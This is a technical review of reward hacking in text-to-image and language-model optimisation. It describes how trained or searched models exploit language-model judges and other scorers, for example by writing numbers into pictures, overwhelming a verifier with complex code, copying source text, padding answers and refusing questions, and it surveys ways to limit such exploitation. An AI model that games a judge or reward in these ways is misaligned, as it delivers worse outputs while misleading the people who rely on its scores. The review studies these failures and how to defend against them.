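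Results from reinforcement learning suggest that gradient-free methods can exploit a scorer when given many more trials. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained this way learned to produce unrealistic pictures full of visual artifacts that scored highly, with a wide range of scorers. An earlier hypothesis, described in the paper, was that reinforcement learning would be more robust than fine-tuning with reward gradients because it needs only the scores. Training builds on results from many pictures, whereas a noise search normally starts afresh for each one. A short search may therefore stop before it reaches such pictures, but the lack of gradients alone doesn't rule them out.

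## How optimised outputs exploit a language-model judge

A language-model judge shares many weaknesses with other scorers and has some of its own because it responds to text. It receives the output, the prompt and the question as one input, so words in the output, whether in a written answer or in a picture, can affect the verdict just as the question does. Most documented exploits come from training, where an algorithm changes a model's weights over thousands of outputs to raise the judge's score. A search at sampling time would find only some of these exploits.

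### Cues in the input and wrong yeses

A single remark in the input can change a judge's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with and without such a remark. On every dataset, adding it reversed some of each judge's correct verdicts, even though the judges could use tools to look for evidence. Researchers have also written text to make judges approve bad outputs. The exploits below arose without anyone designing them, because optimisation favours whatever scores well.

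Judges also mark criteria as met too often. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had five models check answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria, and compared the verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models. The table shows wrong verdicts as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Judge | Wrong yes, medical | Wrong no, medical | Wrong yes, science | Wrong no, science |
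|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All five made more mistakes in favour of the answer than against it. Wrongly accepting an answer is worse for a search, because that answer can become the final output, whereas a wrong rejection usually loses just one good candidate.

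In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, GPT-5.4 also rated the answers as more correct than human raters did, with an average of 1.44 out of 2 compared with 1.24. Their average ratings for whether the answers followed from the source text were almost the same.

### Detailed answers that are wrong

Judges tend to favour answers that offer more information, even if it is false. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of written answers to questions about an image. In one example, the question is what a park is called. The correct answer is that the picture doesn't show the name. The other answer gives a name and adds that it is carved on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question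 directly.

To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer or the less informative one. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 percentage points lower on the second group. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 41 points on one benchmark and 32 on the other. Making the two answers equally long reduced GPT-4o's gap only to 45 points, so a preference for length explains only part of the gap. GPT-4o also decided which answer was more informative, which is a weakness of the design.

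The judges made little use of the image. Without it, GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and two of the six models tested did slightly better. The less informative answer was the better one in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs, so a judge could score well by choosing the more informative answer without looking at the image. When Zou and colleagues raised that share to half, accuracy fell to about 55%, not far above guessing.

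These judges rated text, so the result applies most directly to a search over written outputs, where an invented detail can get a candidate selected. In a search over images, every candidate has the same prompt, so a judge that ignored the picture would give them all the same score. The search would then achieve nothing, but it would not favour bad pictures.

### A number written into the picture

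*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports an early case of an image model exploiting a judge. Its method, DDPO, fine-tunes a diffusion model using only a scorer's outputs, not its gradients. One scorer used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to write a short description of each picture. A second program then measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained.

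When the prompt specified a number of animals, the fine-tuned model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. This worked because LLaVA treated the written number as information about the scene. A person would immediately see that the count was wrong.

The same scorer had a milder side effect on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The pictures matched their prompts much better after optimisation, but nearly all of them also turned into cartoons or artwork, although the scoring did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing household chores may appear mostly as cartoons in the model's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, part of the rise in score came from pictures that were easier to describe but no better for the user.

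### Code that overwhelmed the judge

Text agents have exploited language-model judges in other ways. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in a simulated phone, such as sending messages and updating a calendar. A verifier compares each action that changes something with the correct one, using exact matching for fixed items such as identification numbers and a language model for free text. An agent optimised against this verifier produced increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the language model until Froger and colleagues added a style check.

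A judge working alone was unreliable here even without optimisation. On 450 human-labelled task records, a language model that assessed the whole record had a precision of 0.53, so almost half of the attempts it accepted had failed. The full verifier had a precision of 0.99. Limiting the judge to the free text removes most of its opportunities for error, but optimisation still exploited those that remained.

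*MEMENTO* (2026) trains agents to work through long documents and reports that they frequently reward-hacked the judge, Qwen3-14B, in early runs. Later runs screened answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before grading them, which suggests that the exploits had taken these forms.

### Weak and strong judges under the same pressure

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much a better judge helps. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical or science questions, each of which came with its own list of weighted criteria. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was

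$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. GPT-4o-mini served as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, with identical settings otherwise. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers during training without influencing it.

With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge were rejected by all three panel members. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

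The ranking was the same on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316. Each configuration ran only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of some 53,000 cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Given a prompt for a red cube on a blue sphere, an image judge could make the first mistake by accepting any picture with both objects. Keystone's separate questions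 and lowest-answer rule guard against this mistake.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), more accurate judges were generally exploited less severely. Across 12 pairings of judge and trained model, the correlation between judge accuracy and severity of exploitation was −0.69, with a wide margin of error (−0.94 to −0.14).

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges of mathematics answers, one right 97.9% of the time and the other 93.3%. Training on hard problems exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two kinds of worthless answer on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary answers almost never take those forms, so this weakness barely affects a standard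 accuracy score.

### When the verdicts are right and the answers get worse

A judge can apply its instructions correctly and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

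Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the criteria, which put about 90% of their total weight on rewarding an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% on penalising errors or unwanted content. Longer answers meet more criteria of the first kind. This evidence is correlational, since they did not retrain the model with different weights. A checklist for images that covers only the requested objects has a similar gap, because a malformed hand or an extra limb does not lower the score.

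Copying is an even easier way to raise a score. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that retrieve passages and write an answer based on them. The scorer was a language model trained to decide whether the passages support a given sentence, and the reward was the share of sentences it judged to be supported. A sentence copied from a passage is almost always supported. In answers labelled by people, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones.

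The table shows what happened when Pham and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. Exact match measures how many of the expected facts appear in the answer. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions refused | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
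| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The reward nearly reached its maximum while exact match fell by 18 points. Part of that fall came from the shorter answers, since 14 words can hold fewer facts than 74. The KL penalty kept copying near its original level and the copying penalty cut it to 12%, but each led to another kind of output that the scorer accepts. The model with the copying penalty refused most questions, and two-thirds of its sentences contained so little information that they needed no evidence.

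Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where they could compute an answer's true faithfulness exactly, without a second model to grade it. Training against a lenient scorer led to padded answers. The scorer's rating finished at 0.94, while true faithfulness fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The test used only 96 examples, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

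### What carries over from training to search

The judge receives the generator's output, not its weights. If a picture with a number written in it fools LLaVA when it comes from a fine-tuned generator, an identical picture from an untouched model would fool it too. A search can therefore exploit any of these weaknesses if it finds an output that triggers it.

Lyu and colleagues provide a way to estimate that. In their experiments, the exploit that appeared first was predictable from the starting model's rate of producing it, $p$, and the share of such outputs that the judge accepts, $a$. In all 12 main runs that ended in exploitation, the first exploit was the one with the highest $p \times a$. The judge's acceptance rate alone picked out the right one in only six. For best-of-N, the expected number of accepted exploits among the candidates is

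$$N \times p \times a$$

Bizarre outputs are rare in an untouched model. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds of worthless answer that Lyu and colleagues studied. At that rate, 16 candidates would include one 0.2% of the time and 400 candidates 4% of the time, and the judge might still reject it. Training the untouched model did not produce these exploits either, as control runs showed none after 76,800 answers. Lyu and colleagues first had to add examples of them to the model's fine-tuning data.

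Training can also reach outputs that the original model never produces for a given prompt. Before fine-tuning, the image model used by Black and colleagues had a success rate of zero on "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, because no picture would have earned a reward, but the model improved on it by training on prompts with other animals and activities. An exploit learned on some prompts could spread to others in the same way. Best-of-N can't spread an exploit between prompts, because each search starts again from the same model.

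Other exploits already appear in ordinary outputs, so a search does not have to discover them. Qwen3.5-9B copied 39% of its text before any training on the reward. When Pham and colleagues drew eight answers to each question from models without this training, the answers that copied more scored higher for every model and every collection of questions. Best-of-8 with that scorer would therefore tend to choose answers with more copying. The wrong yeses in the first table also came from unoptimised answers. Padding, invented detail and half-met criteria are all common enough for a small search to select them.

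Search is more vulnerable than training to rare exploits, because best-of-N can return an exploit that appears only once. In the training runs of Lyu and colleagues, an exploit took hold only after earning between 234 and 804 rewards. In their main experiments, no exploit took hold when fewer than about 0.75% of outputs were both worthless and accepted. At that rate, 16 candidates would include an accepted exploit 11% of the time, and 400 candidates would include one 95% of the time. The search would return the exploit only if it outscored the good candidates or won a tie with them.

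Mistakes about individual outputs also matter more in a search than in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", mostly with other models as judges. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer to one question, the trained model memorised that answer, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Such mistakes are therefore a largely local problem in training. A search, however, optimises directly for the prompt it is given, so a mistake about one candidate can determine the result.

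Training does more damage than search when the judge is wrong about a whole category. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, on questions that were not used in training. It even refused most of the capitals that its judges would have accepted. A search can't generalise in this way, so the harm is limited to the judge's errors on the candidates it scores. Replacing the judge may not remove such an error. When one of four judges from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

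Prompt difficulty matters for both. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. On a hard problem, the exploit is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward. A search with eight candidates is in the same situation when the generator can rarely do what the prompt asks. The written number fits this pattern, since image models often get counts wrong. Models that can letter a sign correctly are more likely to write the number by chance than older ones that produce only scribbles. A search that builds on earlier winners could also arrive at the number in stages, if half-formed digits already raised the score.

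The most relevant direct evidence from steered image models is Keystone's large gain on counting prompts, as measured by GenEval's object detector. The detector recognises objects, not text, so a picture with the right number written in it but the wrong number of animals would have failed. With VQAScore as the judge, overall accuracy also kept rising as the number of candidates increased to eight, although some of the selected pictures were still wrong.

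At that scale, better pictures account for much of the gain. The noise searches that scored 400 or 3,200 pictures used reward models, detectors and other trained predictors, so they provide little evidence about how a language-model judge would perform in searches of that size. Yeh and colleagues ran long searches with judges, but the gains were too small to show whether the pictures had improved or the judges had overrated them.

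## Limiting how far the search can exploit the scorer

Researchers have tried to limit the search at every stage, from the source noise to the scorer and the number of candidates. Much of this work concerns methods that follow the scorer's gradient. These methods can ruin a picture within a few dozen steps. Whether a limit also works for black-box steering depends on what it requires from the generator and the scorer.

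### Keeping the noise ordinary

Because unusual noise can lead to abnormal outputs, Tang and colleagues added a penalty for it to Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), their gradient-based search.

The penalty divides the noise array into $m$ short pieces of $k$ values each, with $k=2$ by default. In ordinary noise, the pieces average out close to zero, and the values have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. For each property, a formula gives an upper limit on the probability that random noise would stray as far as this array does. For the average, the limit is

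$$p_1 = \min\left\{1,\; 2\exp\left(-\frac{mM^2}{2k}\right)\right\}$$

where $M$ is the length of the average piece. For a typical array of 16,384 values, the limit is 1 and there is no penalty. For an array in which every value is 1, it is $2e^{-4096}$. An array of zeros passes this test but fails the one for variance. Shuffling ordinary noise leaves it ordinary, so the method also tests shuffled copies, which can reveal patterns that the first arrangement hides. The search then maximises the score plus a multiple of the logarithms of these limits, averaged over the shuffles.

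Tang and colleagues tested the penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with scorers that conflict with the prompt. They maximised brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones, so an animal of the wrong colour is a sign of exploitation. Without the penalty, 50 gradient steps turned a black duck white. With it, the score rose a little more slowly, but two measures of how well the picture matched the prompt stayed higher throughout. In some cases, the search made the background purely bright or dark without changing the animal's colour.

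The penalty made less difference with scorers trained on human preferences, because the noise strayed less even without it. But when the search maximised visual appeal, the penalty stopped the HPSv2 and PickScore ratings from falling. The search took three to five minutes per picture.

Tang and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments with scorers that have no gradients. But the penalty doesn't depend on the scorer, so a black-box search could subtract it from each candidate's score with almost no extra computation, as long as the generator accepts a noise array. It wouldn't help best-of-N, which uses only ordinary noises.

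### Penalising changes in the output

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that restraining the noise is not enough, because tiny changes to it can produce very different pictures. Their proof uses a toy process in which each step multiplies the sample by a constant $\theta$ greater than 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from starting points $z_1$ and $z_2$ is about

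$$\frac{\theta^2-1}{2\sigma^2}\,(z_1-z_2)^2$$

With $\sigma=1$ and starting points 0.1 apart, this is 0.001 for $\theta=1.1$ and 0.5 for $\theta=10$, so no single limit on distance is safe for every network. But for any one network, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting points converge, so the proof doesn't establish how sensitive real image models are. The proof also only partly applies to DNO's penalty, which limits how unusual the noise is, not how far it has moved. Two ordinary noises can produce completely different pictures that are both fine.

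The experiments are better evidence against the penalty. Zhai and colleagues ran DNO with the penalty on, and searches for dark images still produced almost completely black ones, including one that left out the white cat described in the prompt.

Their own method, MIRA, also follows gradients to improve the noise. It aims to penalise the divergence between the pictures that the new noise can produce and those that the original noise can produce. Computing this for images is infeasible, so MIRA substitutes a quantity based on the network's noise estimates:

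$$\text{loss} = -r(x_0) + \beta\,\big(S(z_0) - S(z)\big), \qquad S(z) = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\lVert s(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ is the current noise, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $s(x_t)$ is the network's rescaled noise estimate at step $t$.

This penalty is a loose substitute for the KL divergence. In the published algorithm, $S(z_0)$ is a constant computed once at the start, so it doesn't affect the direction of any update. The remaining term gives a bonus to runs with large noise estimates, wherever they began. Two very different pictures can have the same $S$, and the penalty can become negative, which a true KL divergence cannot. MIRA may still work in practice, but its results are weak evidence about the value of a real limit on divergence. Zhai and colleagues leave the tightness of the approximation to future work.

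The table compares the methods on 45 animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIPScore and preference columns come from the searches for visual appeal. For the preference column, GPT-4o chose between each steered picture and an unsteered one. The PickScore and brightness columns come from separate searches that targeted them.

| Search | Minutes per picture | Visual appeal | CLIPScore | Preferred to unsteered | PickScore | Brightness |
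|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 5.37 | – | – | 20.39 | −0.12 |
| Best-of-50 | 1.6 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 55.6% | 21.37 | 0.11 |
| DNO with penalty | 5 | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42.2% | 25.57 | 0.95 |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60.0% | 21.16 | 0.81 |

DNO greatly raised the visual-appeal score, yet GPT-4o preferred the unsteered pictures more often than not. MIRA avoided this mostly by raising the score very little. Best-of-50 raised the score more than twice as much as MIRA in a third of the time, and GPT-4o preferred only two fewer of its pictures. MIRA's advantage is clearer for brightness, where it achieved 87% of DNO's gain and best-of-50 achieved only about a fifth. Very bright pictures are rare among ordinary outputs, so best-of-50's independent draws seldom include one.

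In comparisons on the same prompts, GPT-4o chose MIRA's picture over DNO's 80% of the time for visual appeal, 78% for brightness and 64% for darkness. The instructions favoured MIRA because they told GPT-4o to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and saturation, which are typical faults of DNO's pictures. When 100 people chose the picture they would rather have, MIRA won 80.3% of comparisons, which supports the result for visual appeal. Its share fell to 55.8% on Stable Diffusion XL with HPSv2 as the scorer.

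None of these evaluations compares the two methods at the same score. DNO passes through a visual-appeal score of 5.65 early in its run, and an image from that point might look as good as MIRA's. Without a comparison at equal scores, the gain could come from either the penalty or weaker optimisation.

MIRA-DPO extends the method to scorers without gradients. It generates pictures from two noises, uses the scorer to pick the better one, and updates both noises to widen the gap between the winner's value of $S(z_0)-S(z)$ and the loser's. The update needs gradients through the generator, so the scorer can be closed but the generator can't. The scorer also has very little influence, because it only determines which noise is pushed towards larger noise estimates and which towards smaller ones. Zhai and colleagues demonstrate MIRA-DPO with pictures for two prompts, a blue pig and a yellow rabbit,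 steered towards a small JPEG file size. The animals remained visible, while DNO's pictures became nearly blank. One scorer and two prompts can't show whether the method would work with a language-model judge.

### Searching only the coarse part of the noise

Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, restrict which parts of the noise can change. Their method splits the array into a coarse part and a fine part with a wavelet transform, then freezes the fine part. At the default setting, the search controls only the average of each 16-by-16 block of values. That leaves 256 numbers to search for Stable Diffusion XL, out of 65,536. The method then proceeds as follows:

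1. Draw 10 sets of coarse values from a bell curve, combine each with the frozen fine part, then generate and score the pictures.
2. Keep the five best found so far, and move and reshape the bell curve to fit them.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out, then draw the final picture's coarse values from the fitted curve.

Coarse changes to the noise affect the picture much more than fine ones. In the paper's simplified theory, a change's influence falls with its spatial frequency $\omega$ as $\omega^{-b/2}$, where $b$ describes how quickly detail fades in the model's compressed images. Ye and colleagues measured $b \approx 1.29$ for Stable Diffusion XL, so a pattern ten times finer has a bit under a quarter of the influence. This helps explain why a small change to the noise sometimes transforms a picture and sometimes barely alters it.

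With 200 pictures per search on Stable Diffusion XL, the method scored 6.55 for visual appeal and 1.62 on ImageReward, while best-of-200 scored 6.35 and 1.54. In another experiment, the same optimiser scored 5.96 for visual appeal when it searched the whole array and 6.49 when it searched just the coarse part.

Ye and colleagues argue that freezing the fine part prevents reward hacking, because reward hacking relies on fine patterns. However, the frozen values are in the noise, and the network builds the picture's texture from the whole array, so changing the coarse values changes the texture too. Many exploits are also coarse, such as brighter pictures, plain backgrounds and hidden subjects. The search can still find these when the fine part is frozen, and the higher scores suggest that it reaches high-scoring pictures faster than an unrestricted search does. It also builds on candidates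 it selected earlier, so the N-fold limit on best-of-N doesn't apply.

The comparison with DNO consists of pictures for four prompts, steered for PickScore on Stable Diffusion XL. As DNO's scores rose over 30 steps, unnatural textures appeared in its pictures. But Spectral Evolution Search averaged a PickScore of 23.97 in its main test, and DNO passed that level within five steps on three of the four prompts. DNO's later pictures were therefore optimised much more heavily than those from Spectral Evolution Search. Ye and colleagues left DNO out of their main tables because its quality was unstable, so they give no measured rate of exploitation for either method.

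They also used four other scorers to check pictures optimised for one scorer, and their method generally beat the alternatives on those too. This suggests that the gains don't come only from exploiting flaws specific to one scorer, but four of the five scorers build on CLIP and may share its errors.

The search works with a closed judge. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-30B rate pictures from 0 to 10 in the role of a photographer, artist, researcher or designer, with detailed criteria for each role. Pictures optimised for the researcher had cleaner backgrounds, and those optimised for the photographer had stronger light and shadow. These results are also examples rather than measurements.

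### Applying the reward gradually

Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), which Sunwoo Kim, Minkyu Kim and Dongmin Park introduced in 2025, is a particle method like Feynman–Kac steering. It gives previews little influence early in denoising, when they are least reliable. As *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains, DAS multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma_t$ that rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so each preview contributes

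$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma_t\, r(\hat{x}_0)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose two previews score 0.9 and 0.4, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. At full strength, the first gets 148 times the weight of the second and would almost certainly eliminate it. With $\gamma_t = 0.1$, it gets only 1.65 times the weight, and both will probably survive until the previews are clearer.

DAS needs the scorer's gradient. According to *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), it shifts each denoising step in the direction that raises the preview's score, then corrects for the shift in the particles' weights. The gradual schedule doesn't depend on the gradient, so one could add it to Feynman–Kac steering, which uses only scores, but the benefit would need separate testing.

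The schedule protects more against misleading previews than against a misleading scorer. With enough particles, DAS samples from the same tilted distribution as any other correct method, so a finished picture that the scorer overrates still gets extra probability because of its inflated score, and the value of $\lambda$ limits how much.

Zhai and colleagues compared DAS with MIRA at equal running time. With GPT-4o as the judge, DAS won on 28 of 45 prompts for visual appeal, but MIRA won about four-fifths of the comparisons for brightness and darkness. DAS used 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 9.0 for MIRA and 2.6 for best-of-50.

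### Combining several scorers

An output that gets an undeservedly high score from one scorer may not get one from another. Ma and colleagues relied on this when they chose pictures by average rank on ImageReward, CLIPScore and a predictor of visual appeal. Suppose one of 96 pictures ranks first with one scorer but 50th and 60th with the others. Its average rank is 37, so it loses to a picture that ranks tenth with all three. Using ranks also avoids having to put the three scores on a common scale.

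Adding a scorer helps only if it measures something the user wants. On DrawBench with best-of-96, the combination raised Gemini's average rating to 88.18, compared with 87.09 for ImageReward alone, the best single scorer. On T2I-CompBench, however, ImageReward alone did better in all six categories, including shape, where it scored 0.627 and the combination scored 0.596. Ma and colleagues attribute the combination's lower scores to the visual-appeal predictor, which ignores the prompt.

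Another option is to scale the scores to similar ranges and add them. Unlike ranks, the sum preserves the size of each difference, but one hugely inflated score can outweigh all the others. Such a sum could also guide Sampling Demons, the method of Yeh and colleagues.

The main weakness of both approaches is that scorers often make the same mistakes. If $K$ scorers each have errors with a variance of $\sigma_e^2$, and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

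$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Adding scorers shrinks only the second term, the error they don't share. If quality and error are again normally distributed with equal spread, best-of-16 with one scorer improves quality by 1.25 standard deviations. With three scorers whose errors are independent, the gain is 1.53. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the gain is 1.29, and even an unlimited number of such scorers would raise it only to 1.32. High correlations are plausible for reward models that share CLIP features or training data. Yue and Vance found that language-model judges from different companies also tend to reject the same correct answers.

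SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, chooses the weights by testing the scorers. Wang and colleagues, who introduced it in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine reward models and generators in one total:

$$\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(x)$$

The term $s_i$ is the score from a reward model, or the log-probability that a generator gives the output. The method adjusts the weights $\omega_i$ to maximise true quality on a small calibration set, here 200 questions with known answers, and then keeps them fixed. A weight can be negative. In the experiment with an artificial scorer of adjustable accuracy, the learned weight made the scorer's choice count against an answer when the scorer did worse than guessing.

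On GSM8K arithmetic problems, Wang and colleagues used four small language models. One wrote up to 200 solutions, and all four rated how probable each solution was. Combining the ratings with calibrated weights usually did better than simply adding them or using any single model's ratings, and accuracy rose more steadily as the number of solutions grew. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the solutions, its own ratings got a weight of about zero, while those of Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model, got 33.9. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote them, every method helped only slightly.

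Wang and colleagues did not test diffusion models. Computing the probability of a finished image takes many extra network evaluations, and closed generators don't provide it, so a user would probably combine only scorers. Calibration also takes more work for images, because no program can look up the right answer. With 16 candidates for each of 200 prompts, people would have to rate 3,200 images. Calibration can reduce the weight of a scorer that is often wrong, but it can't correct an error that all the scorers share. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of correlated scorers to future work.

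### Limiting the budget

The simplest way to limit exploitation is to search less. For best-of-N, a smaller N limits how much more common overrated outputs can become. Gradient methods can stop after fewer steps. In their tests with darkness, Zhai and colleagues found that stopping early or increasing MIRA's penalty gave pictures that matched the prompt better but had lower scores.

Another option is to generate the same number of candidates but choose less strictly. Soft best-of-N, which Wang and colleagues use to apply SLOP, picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. Suppose 15 candidates score 6 and one overrated candidate scores 8. Ordinary best-of-16 always returns the overrated one. Soft best-of-16 returns it 33% of the time with $\lambda=1$ and 15% with $\lambda=2$. However, it would pass over a picture that deserved its 8 just as often.

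A search can also stop at the first candidate that scores above a threshold. This saves computation on easy prompts, but it doesn't prevent exploitation on hard ones, where a larger share of the accepted outputs pass only by exploiting the scorer.

The user needs information other than the scores to decide when to stop the search, because the scores keep rising whether or not the outputs improve.

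A second scorer can help show when the search is exploiting the first. Tang and colleagues tracked HPSv2 and PickScore while optimising visual appeal, and one could stop the search when such scores start to fall. They may fall too late if the scorers share errors. A score used to decide when to stop also becomes part of the search, so it is no longer an independent check on the result.

Calibrating the search against known quality is more reliable. For best-of-N, a user could generate 16 candidates for each of 200 typical prompts, have people rate the scorer's top choice among the first one, two, four, eight and 16, and then use the N with the highest average rating. This takes about 600 ratings, because each doubling changes the top choice only half the time on average. These ratings can't reliably reveal rare exploits. If one output in 1,000 fools the scorer, such an output would win on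 only about three of the 200 prompts at N = 16. The chosen N may also be too large for prompts that are harder than those in the calibration set.

### What works with a closed judge and a closed generator

The table lists what each restraint needs. "Full access" means that the user runs the generator and can compute gradients through it.

| Restraint | From the scorer | From the generator |
|---|---|---|
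| Noise penalty | Scores | Accepts a noise array |
| MIRA | Gradient | Full access |
| MIRA-DPO | A choice between two pictures | Full access |
| Spectral Evolution Search | Scores | Accepts a noise array |
| DAS | Gradient | Full access |
| Several scorers | Scores from each | Finished outputs |
| SLOP with scorers only | Scores, plus a calibration set | Finished outputs |
| Smaller N or soft selection | Scores | Finished outputs |

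Some image services accept a seed, a whole number that the service turns into a noise array. A seed isn't enough for the noise penalty or Spectral Evolution Search, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated arrays. The user can repeat a picture but can't make a small change to its noise.

A user with a closed judge and a closed generator can therefore keep N small, choose less strictly and add scorers. The added scorers should work differently from the judge. For instance, a number written in the picture would not fool an object detector. A few hundred human ratings would help set N, $\lambda$ and the weights.

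Such a user also has some protection by default, because a closed generator with a fixed prompt allows only independent draws, so the N-fold limit applies. Rewording the prompt in response to the scores removes that protection, because each new prompt builds on the samples that scored highest before.

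## Checking whether higher scores mean better outputs

The search raises scores whether or not the outputs improve, so checking for improvement requires a held-out evaluator (a person or scorer not used in the search). But an evaluator with weaknesses similar to the scorer's will overrate the same outputs.

The score-plus-error model gives an idea of how much this matters. In the example of best-of-16 with bell-curve errors, the winner's true quality was 1.25 standard deviations above average and its score was 2.5. Suppose the evaluator's errors have the same spread as the scorer's, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The evaluator's average rating of the winner is then

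$$1.25\,(1+\rho)$$

This gives the right answer if the errors are unrelated, but if $\rho$ is 0.8, it gives 2.25, almost twice the real gain. Both evaluators are equally accurate on random outputs, so an ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish them.

Asking the same judge again, or asking a different one, doesn't remove errors that the judgments share. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again and to fool other judges.

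### Accuracy on random outputs and on selected ones

Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with 90% of images correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A judge accepts every correct image and 10% of the wrong ones. If the system generates one image per prompt, 9% of the images that pass are wrong. If it instead tries up to 16 times per prompt and releases the first image that passes, nearly every hard prompt gets an image too, and 24% of the released images are wrong, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

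*Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with the image model FLUX.1-dev and 800 prompts from GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. One vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, selected which images to release, and another, Qwen3-VL, evaluated them by answering a yes-or-no question about each requirement in the prompt. The loss was 1 minus the geometric mean of Qwen3-VL's probabilities of "yes", so a loss of 0 means it gave "yes" a probability of 1 for every requirement. The paper set a threshold on individual images from half of the prompts. Accepted images for the other half had an average loss of 0.211, compared with 0.310 for the images that the 16-try system released.

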